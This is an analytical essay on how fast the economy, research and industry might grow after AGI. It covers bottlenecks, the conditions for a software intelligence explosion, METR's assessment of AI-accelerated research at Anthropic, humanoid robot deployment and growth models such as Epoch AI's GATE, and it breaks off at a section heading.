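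Firms don't need to check everything. A factory tests a sample of its bolts, and a manager reads only some of what her staff write. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using unchecked AI work, causing hidden damage that builds up over time. In that case, a shortage of checkers wouldn't keep measured growth low, but the growth would be worth less than it appeared and more likely to end badly.

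Weak links make such errors damaging, as Neely's 68% shows. In November 2026 a new router at a single radio facility in Arkansas flooded the American aviation network with data and led to a nationwide ground stop. Days later, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, which delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews worked around it by hand. Neely warns that people lose these manual skills as automation succeeds.

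These failures also show why σ probably depends on how much time people have to adapt. On the day a system breaks, almost nothing can replace it, so a σ as low as 0.2 seems reasonable. Given ten or twenty years, an airline can redesign its procedures, retrain its crews and buy different equipment. A growth forecast for the years after AGI should use the long-run value. If that value is closer to 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would add about 50% to output even if no worker changed jobs.

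## Whether automated research would speed up technology

Technology can change faster than the economy. A theorem or a drug design exists as soon as somebody finds it, but it adds to GDP only after firms have turned it into something people buy. The Foundation for American Innovation's forecast of rapid discovery without rapid growth is therefore at least possible.

Technology didn't speed up when the world increased its research workforce many times over. This weakens the most obvious reason to expect faster discovery from AGI, which is that it would supply far more researchers.

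### Why more researchers have brought only steady progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that yearly progress per unit of research had fallen in the fields it examined. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing more slowly.

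Chip researchers became about 7% less productive each year, and the industry made up for it by employing about 7% more of them. If it had instead doubled its research staff once and then stopped hiring, chips would have improved twice as fast at first. But the researchers would have used up the easier ideas sooner, and after about seven years the pace would have fallen back to where it started. If AGI provided a large but fixed number of researchers, the same thing would happen on a bigger scale.

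Research gets harder much more slowly in some fields than in others. Each doubling of research effort on chips came with about five doublings in transistor count, whereas in the economy as a whole a doubling of effort eventually makes technology only about 25% better. The effect of AI on technological progress therefore depends heavily on which research it speeds up.

### The condition for runaway progress

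AI research is unusual because its results can enlarge its own workforce. If a company's automated researchers find a way to run each of them on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many. This larger group can then look for the next improvement, although it will probably be harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating in this way without any additional chips or human researchers. Whether one happens depends on how many times the effective number of AI researchers doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. Call this number *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, because each doubling of effort then more than pays for the next. The time each doubling takes follows a simple rule:

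length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1 − *r*)

The table shows how this works if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total time | AI researchers at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 15, 18, 22, 28 | 7.9 years | 11 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 32 |
| 1.07 | 12, 11, 11, 10, 10 | 4.5 years | 41 |
| 1.5 | 12, 8, 6, 4, 3 | 2.8 years | 181 |

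With *r* at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the number of AI researchers would become infinite after about three and a half years if nothing outside the equation intervened. Automated research would still be valuable if *r* fell short of the threshold. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows down, but the company has eleven times as many effective researchers after eight years, using only the chips it started with.

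Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a sudden change. At 1.07, close to the best current estimate, five doublings take only half a year less than they would at a steady pace. Growth would still look like an ordinary exponential for most of the 2030s, and the equation wouldn't reach infinity for about 21 years.

### What the estimates say about software

The economist Tadepalli (2026) derives the 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year (1.33 halvings), while research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year (1.24 doublings). Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07, which he compares with earlier estimates for several kinds of software.

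| Evidence | Estimate of *r* | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% less |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 46% less |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 | 13% and 16% less |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% more |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but almost all the ranges include values on both sides of it. The estimates are also probably too high, because AI companies were buying far more computing power for experiments while they were hiring more people. If some of the progress came from those experiments, the estimates overstate how much the researchers contributed.

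The size of the error depends on how much experiments matter. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), states that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. If computing power for experiments had grown as quickly and mattered as much as staff, total research input would have doubled about 1.6 times a year, and each doubling would have yielded about 0.8 doublings of efficiency. Under those assumptions, if AI doubled the number of researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, efficiency would rise by only about 0.4 of a doubling, far below the threshold.

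### More researchers and better ones

Tadepalli wrote a new model because of another flaw in counting effective researchers. The standard equations assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord (2026) makes a similar point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calling the process in such equations a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

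Tadepalli distinguishes between AI's efficiency, meaning how much research each chip produces on tasks AI can do, and its capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back research, as weak links hold back production. Improving capability alone spreads the same total amount of AI labour, from a fixed number of chips, over more and more tasks.

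Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly, using METR's "time horizon". The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people did 20% of the work before a doubling, they would do about 8% after it.

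He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software, and counts only that share because a software-only explosion would not have more computing power. Capability still improves about 3.5 times as fast as the threshold requires, while efficiency barely passes. When he varied all the inputs within the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

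His more useful finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the rate of efficiency progress, which researchers could measure much better than they do now.

The capability result is less certain than it looks. METR's tasks are relatively well specified, and choosing a promising research direction may not be like doing a longer task of that kind. If AI still couldn't make some judgments however long its time horizon became, Tadepalli's model would overstate how quickly the human share shrinks. But the model would understate progress if AI became much better than any person at choosing what to work on, because it treats that as equivalent to doing the same task more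 cheaply.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, and chips used for those experiments can't run automated researchers at the same time.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Two versions of the calculation give opposite answers. In the simpler version, the elasticity is well above one, so additional researchers could easily make up for a lack of chips. The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, which require more computing power as those models grow.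 The elasticity is then about zero, so additional researchers would not speed up progress without more computing power.

Neither version seems to describe AGI accurately. Researchers learn a lot from small experiments, and better researchers run fewer pointless ones. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers will still need large tests. The data cover only four companies and about ten years, so it isn't surprising that the answer depends on the assumption.

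Time is a constraint even when chips are plentiful. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year, however large each improvement is. He shows that growth can then still be faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite on a particular date. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

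Adding researchers can speed up research only so much, because a thousand researchers can run a thousand experiments at once but can't use an experiment's result to design the next one until it finishes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this limit has seldom mattered much because most fields have been short of researchers. The limit could matter far more if automation made research effort grow extremely quickly. Estimates of *r* based on historical data would then be too optimistic, because the workforce used to grow slowly enough for research to be organised around the limit.

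### Feedback from the rest of the economy

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself might keep going with help from other fields of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model with several connected fields. They began their slides for an earlier version, titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by quoting the view that it is enough, because automated AI engineers could solve the problems that still prevented the automation of everything else.

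Davidson and colleagues' model adds two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps researchers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software again. In the economic loop, a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other fields produces infinite growth within six years.

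Moore's law suggests why even the 5% might matter. Suppose that *r* for software alone is 0.8, so progress would slow down. Suppose also that each doubling of AI researchers adds 5% of a doubling to research on chips. If chips respond as they did in the past, with five doublings for each doubling of research effort, this adds 0.25 to *r*, bringing it to 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. Counting the income from a growing economy would raise *r* further.

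The delay is the weakest part of this argument for the 2030s. A better algorithm can be used the same day, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips. Chip research may also become less responsive than it was. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, a stronger assumption than the partial automation companies report today. If full automation happened in 2035, the six years would end in 2041, and the start could easily come later and the six years could easily stretch longer.

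Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Growth in the Jones and Tonetti model depends on the same condition, so the two teams disagree less about theory than about how quickly AI would take over tasks.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including results for unreleased models.

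They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and its later gains are therefore exaggerated.

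The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. This makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

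METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

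If both figures were right, twelve times as much research labour would have produced only 1.8 times as much progress, and each doubling of labour would have raised the pace by about 18%, which would be good evidence of severe bottlenecks. But the true increase in useful labour is probably much smaller than twelvefold, so the returns to extra labour could be higher than these figures imply. METR gives the employees' answers very little weight because they came from quick, informal polls on the company's messaging system. An engineer may also finish her own tasks much faster while a training run still holds up the project.

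Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others a "road map."

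The redactions cover bottlenecks, which matter most for what happens next. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, data, training or experiments that would stop further progress within a year. However, its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and it says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are still quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

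The finding is still good evidence that AI can speed up AI research substantially, even with people in charge. It undermines the idea that more research labour is useless without a matching increase in chips. But it can't show whether *r* is above one, because progress would speed up while AI was taking over more of the work whether *r* was 0.7 or 1.5. The difference would appear only once AI did nearly all the research, when the pace would keep rising at 1.5 but begin to fall at 0.7.

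METR's estimate also applies only to tasks whose results are easy to check. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. Yet three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, which suggests the generation time is already fairly short, at least when projects overlap.

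### Mathematics moves first

Even a very fast loop in AI research would not necessarily speed up all technology equally. The fields that have changed most by late 2026 are those in which a computer can test the answer. Genewein and colleagues' list of the year's results includes two proofs by AI systems. One shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. The other proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

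Software engineering has similar advantages. AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another AI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

An AI working on a proof can try an approach, find the mistake and try again thousands of times without a physical experiment. This makes mathematics a good test of whether AI can do original intellectual work, and AI's results there should count heavily against the view that it can only repeat what people already know. They are much weaker evidence that AI would speed up technology as a whole, because few famous theorems lead directly to a product and most inventors have to find out how something behaves in the physical world.

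The cost of such work should also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual decline, a task that cost $1 billion would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. If AGI were at first too expensive for most research, that would probably delay its wider use by a few years.

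### A century of progress in a decade

Some people expect the rest of science to speed up almost as much. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would speed up biology roughly tenfold, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a similar speedup to technology, with a century of progress in a decade.

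Fitting a century of research into a decade would take a large but not absurd number of researchers. If research effort kept growing at about 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, the next century's research would equal about 1,260 years of research at today's level. Doing it all in a decade would take an average of about 126 times today's effort. If researchers often duplicated one another's work, so that doubling their number raised the pace by only about 40%, it would take almost 1,000 times today's effort.

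Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, better algorithms and higher spending together have multiplied effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that growth continued after AI had matched the world's human researchers, effective computing power would increase 126-fold in a little over two years and 1,000-fold in three. The claim that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade could therefore still be true without a software explosion, even if *r* is well below one, provided AI can do the whole job of research.

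That matters because the slow tasks set the pace of invention in the model that the economist Benjamin Jones helped develop and Clancy used to argue against Besiroglu. A simplified version assumes that the tasks are done one after another and that AI speeds up only some of them.

| Share of research time that AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if that part goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
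|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A tenfold acceleration is possible only if AI can speed up at least 90% of a field's research, and at exactly 90%, that part would have to take no time at all. Mathematics and much of software might qualify. Medicine clearly doesn't if its sequence of steps stays the same.

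Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even an infinitely intelligent designer could have saved only a few days, because almost all the time went into testing and production. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and governments and companies cut this to eleven months by paying for several stages to run at once.

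Drugs designed with AI have faced the same delay. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target and a candidate drug for a lung disease in about 18 months, finishing in 2021. Results from a trial with 71 patients appeared in a journal in 2025, and larger trials were still to come. Even if AI had done the first 18 months of work in a day, most of the development time would have remained.

Amodei acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that people and laws slow things down. But he argues that AI could shorten the slow parts too, by designing better experiments, building better instruments and directing laboratory work. He notes that scientists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. More researchers looking for such uses might have found this one much sooner.

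This reply is strong when the delay comes from nobody having had the idea. Better judgment would also help with drug trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI could raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

But producing more new drugs each year is different from making a century of progress. Biologists often can't choose the next experiment until they have seen the results of the last one. If each experiment takes a year, ten of them done one after another take ten years, even with a million AI biologists. Simulations could replace some of these experiments, but only where scientists already have enough data to trust the simulation, and much of that data has to come from laboratories. Systems like the one Genewein and colleagues mention, in which AI agents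 propose and rank new uses for existing drugs, give those laboratories more ideas to test.

Materials science lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine in how much physical testing slows research. A computer can generate thousands of candidate battery materials in an afternoon, and a laboratory can make and test many samples at once without risk to patients. Researchers can also speed up ageing tests with heat or rapid charging, although they need slower tests to confirm that the results hold in ordinary use.

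On this evidence, an AGI confined to computers would probably speed up mathematics and software many times over, and laboratory science perhaps two- to fivefold in its first decade. Medicine would probably speed up less at first. If such an AGI arrived in 2035, most new drugs reaching patients in 2040 would be ones companies were already testing in 2035. Going much faster would require far more laboratories, instruments and skilled workers. The AGI could design the laboratories and instruments but couldn't build them.

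## How fast robots, chips and power plants could be built

When intellectual work becomes much cheaper, the other things needed for production become more valuable. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $60,000 pays for architects, engineers, lawyers and sales staff. If AGI did their work for almost nothing, the price would fall to $340,000 and more people would want to build. Each house would still need as many bricklayers and electricians, so demand for those workers would rise and they could charge more until other people learned their trades or somebody built machines to do the work. Machine tools, power stations and land would gain value for the same reason.

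Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AGI to start a boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories. He thinks machines would do the physical work too by the end of the boom, because an AI that can do every remote job can also control a robot. Since the 1940s, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery. In his view, these machines have long been good enough for skilled work and have lacked only a cheap operator.

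That argument is strong on control but weaker on cost, because a warehouse can't afford the kind of expensive manipulator, in frequent need of repair, that a nuclear laboratory can.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Most are arms that do one job in one place. A general-purpose robot would have to switch between jobs as a person does, and humanoids come closest to that. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes most of humanoids' factory work as trials, and predicts that specialised robots will remain cheaper and more reliable for jobs such as welding car bodies.

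One of the better-documented trials is at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, where about a dozen humanoids load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds per load, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. If each part needed one load, a skilled worker could have loaded them all in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

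Over 11 months, a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure placed metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. It placed about three parts for each of the more than 30,000 cars that International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* says the trial "helped build". The work took about 1,250 hours, or seven months for one full-time employee.

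Reliability is improving quickly. The electronics and car maker Xiaomi reported that a humanoid fitting fasteners succeeded 90.2% of the time in March 2026 and 98% in July, according to Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*. At one attempt every 76 seconds, a 98% success rate still means about one failure an hour. In November Xiaomi showed humanoids sorting parts through an eight-hour shift, but didn't say how many errors they made or how often people stepped in.

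Robots do worse in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. These are Figure's own results, but a company trying to impress customers is unlikely to have invented a 44% failure rate.

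Tesla has the largest production plans. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the company has started making its Optimus humanoid on a line designed for a million a year. Elon Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate, and doesn't expect to supply other companies until around the end of 2027. The robot's hands, AI and durability all still need work. Tesla has published neither a production count nor a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the scarcest part will limit how fast Tesla can build the robots.

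### From thousands of robots to millions

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist, and even shipment counts differ. For the first half of 2026, An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped worldwide. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts the figure above 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* attributes such differences to companies defining humanoids and shipments differently. Shipments are clearly growing, though, as Smart Analytics Global counted only 5,100 in the first half of 2025.

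The firm forecasts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which is growth of 70% a year. If that pace continued, factories would make about 7 million in 2035 and 100 million in 2040. Even if none wore out, there would be only about 17 million in 2035, compared with some 3.6 billion human workers, and nearly 250 million in 2040. On this trend, an AGI that arrived in 2035 would have few robots to control at first, but might have many five years later.

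AGI could steepen the trend by making each robot more useful. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At ZhaoFeng's speed it would take about 15 weeks, not counting repairs, electricity and supervision. One of the problems Musk listed was keeping Optimus from wearing out after a month. A robot that wore out that soon would never earn back its price.

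Humanoid prices are already low enough for the argument to work if the robots become more durable. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. But there seems to be little data on whether buyers recover the cost (PYMNTS, *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*). American firms would also have trouble buying the cheapest machines, because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids and the US government banned imports of some of them in July 2026.

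### How quickly industry could copy itself

If robots could do all the work in a factory that makes robots, and in the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it, industry could expand without waiting for workers. How fast it could expand depends mostly on how long machines take to produce new machines worth as much as themselves. If that takes one year and the owners reinvest half the output, capital grows by 50% a year, not counting wear and tear. If it takes five years, capital grows by 10% a year.

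| Time for machines to produce their own value | Growth with half reinvested | Growth if 10% wears out each year | Doubling time after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 40% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 25% | 15% | 5 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 0% | never |

Latham-Proença had to guess this number, but Binder estimates it from input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity and furnaces, and making furnaces takes steel. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together while supplying one another.

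Assuming no new technology, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything, and in well under two years once he allows for construction time. With half the output going to consumers, it would double every 20 months, or grow about 52% a year. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the machines need.

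Binder's figure is much higher than American capital's current output of 40 cents a year per dollar would suggest. Much of that capital is houses, offices and roads, which serve people and are mostly unnecessary for a growing stock of machines. Binder describes an economy that makes machine tools, steel and power stations, so his rate applies to physical output, not GDP.

The calculation is better evidence of what industry could eventually do than of what would happen soon after AGI. Input-output tables show what a steelworks bought in 2017, when its suppliers had time to plan, but not how quickly those suppliers could triple their deliveries. The person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, seems right in commenting that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

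Binder himself models a slower transition. He expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy mostly makes things for consumers and the machine tools for building robots are scarce. A doubling in five years would mean growth of 15% a year, and a doubling in eight years would mean about 9%. If AGI arrived in 2035, most of the extraordinary growth would therefore come after 2040, but even 9% a year is well above mild acceleration.

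Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this process an "industrial explosion". *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output eventually doubling every week.

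The first phase matters most for the 2030s, because it needs no robots. An AGI that could see through a camera on a worker's helmet could talk a former accountant through wiring a house, so less skill would be lost when office workers move to physical jobs. Weekly doubling would come only at the end of the process and depends on manufacturing methods that nobody has. It also couldn't last, since ten weeks of it would multiply output about a thousandfold.

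### What would delay growth and what would cap it

Electricity generation would probably be one of the slowest parts to expand. Binder expects it to double in about four years after AGI and again in the next two. China roughly tripled its generation between 2000 and 2010, doubling about every six years, in one of the fastest expansions of a large power system. American generation barely grew between 2007 and 2023.

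Connecting to the grid also delays new power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. AGI could do the engineering studies in days, but crews would still have to build the lines and landowners would still have to agree to them. Companies can avoid some of the wait with batteries or generators on site. According to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla reports that orders for its large batteries are at a record, partly for this reason, but battery supply is the limit on how fast it can make more vehicles.

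Chip factories are also slow to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) notes in November that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, while Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. A single company can grow that fast by taking a larger share of existing chips, but the industry as a whole can't grow that way.

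The same applies to memory chips, which phones and PCs also use. If AI already used half of the world's memory capacity, for example, taking the other half would double its use only once. Further growth would require new factories, and until they opened, some of the growth in AI would come at the expense of other products.

All of these are delays rather than permanent limits on output, because people or robots can build more power stations, grids and factories. But several delays of three to five years that only partly overlap could easily last through the rest of the 2030s.

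Mineral shortages would mostly cause delays. Mining is only about 1% of output, so if every mineral became ten times as costly to extract, everything else would cost roughly 9% more to make, and an economy that would have doubled in 12 months would take about 13. But a factory may be unable to do without a mineral even if it spends little on it. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists restrictions on rare-earth magnets from China among the robot's unsolved problems. Magnets are a small part of the robot's cost, but its motors need them. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, although a trade agreement could end this shortage sooner.

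Oil is different because the world can't make more of it. Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing all fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years, which is still growth of over 40% a year.

Heat and land eventually cap output, but they leave room for an enormous acceleration first. If the world used a hundred times as much energy as it does now and got it from nuclear plants, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Supplying that much energy with today's solar farms would take roughly all the world's land. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach this limit within seven years unless it became far more efficient.

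Permit rules can delay industrial growth, as when a power line waits five years for approval, or cap it, as when a country never approves new lines.

### A model that starts with computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that has to pay for its AI, whereas growth models usually treat AI as arriving from outside the economy. Each year, part of the world's output is spent on chips and on research that makes chips and software more efficient. Some of the resulting computing power is used to train AI, and more training lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. The rest is used to run "digital workers" that do those tasks, and their extra output pays for more chips. The model roughly represents limits on factories by making it disproportionately expensive to expand the stock of chips very quickly.

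During automation, the simulated economy grows at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year, or about 6% to 60%. Epoch AI found that, with the default settings, growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The researchers then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how far automation will go, and displaced workers never find other jobs. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

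Epoch AI stresses that these figures aren't forecasts, and other results show why. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which two Epoch AI researchers call extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025.

In a milder result, spending on computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware is growing roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold rise would take a little over four years, and spending would equal the world's entire output two and a half years later. Investment growth therefore has to slow before the mid-2030s unless the economy has begun to grow much faster.

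The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, object that users of the model can't choose settings that avoid a boom. Even with the most pessimistic settings allowed, Benzell got world growth of 10% in 2030. They also see no justification for the S-shaped curve that turns computing power into automated tasks, or for a single all-knowing planner who makes every investment decision. And they find it absurd that the model treats all tasks as equally easy to substitute for one another, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

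That last assumption also helps explain why GATE and the Jones and Tonetti model produce such different results. GATE's default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited AI labour in 40% of tasks would then make labour as a whole about 2.2 times as productive, even if no worker changed jobs. With Jones and Tonetti's own elasticity of 0.3, labour would be only about 1.24 times as productive. Epoch AI reports that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent fast growth in GATE, presumably because investment keeps adding digital workers. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, doubts that any fixed elasticity is right, because AI that assists experts today may supervise or replace them later.

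In Epoch AI's GATE model, software can replace people at every task, including physical ones, without robots. Epoch AI admits this flaw, which is the model's most serious one for an AGI confined to computers. The *GATE* paper doesn't separate manual from mental work, partly because there are no good estimates of what robots would cost and produce. The model therefore leaves out the years it would take to build tens of millions of robots, and its growth rates for partial automation are probably much too high for the first years after AGI.

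The model also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, such as technical progress outside AI. The AI researcher Greenblatt objects that it in effect ignores AI that is better than people, including AI that could build chip factories faster. Better planning might well cut a year from a schedule like TSMC's in Arizona. Cutting the schedule to a few months would take a construction workforce that works day and night and a ready supply of the machines that go inside the factory, and AGI would first have to get both built.

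## How quickly firms and governments would put AGI to use

An AGI confined to computers could take over office work without waiting for robots or new factories, if there were enough chips to run it. But firms would have to hand the work over, and governments would have to let them. Adopting earlier technologies took decades, mostly because a new machine was of little use until people had reorganized their work around it.

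### Forty years to redesign a factory

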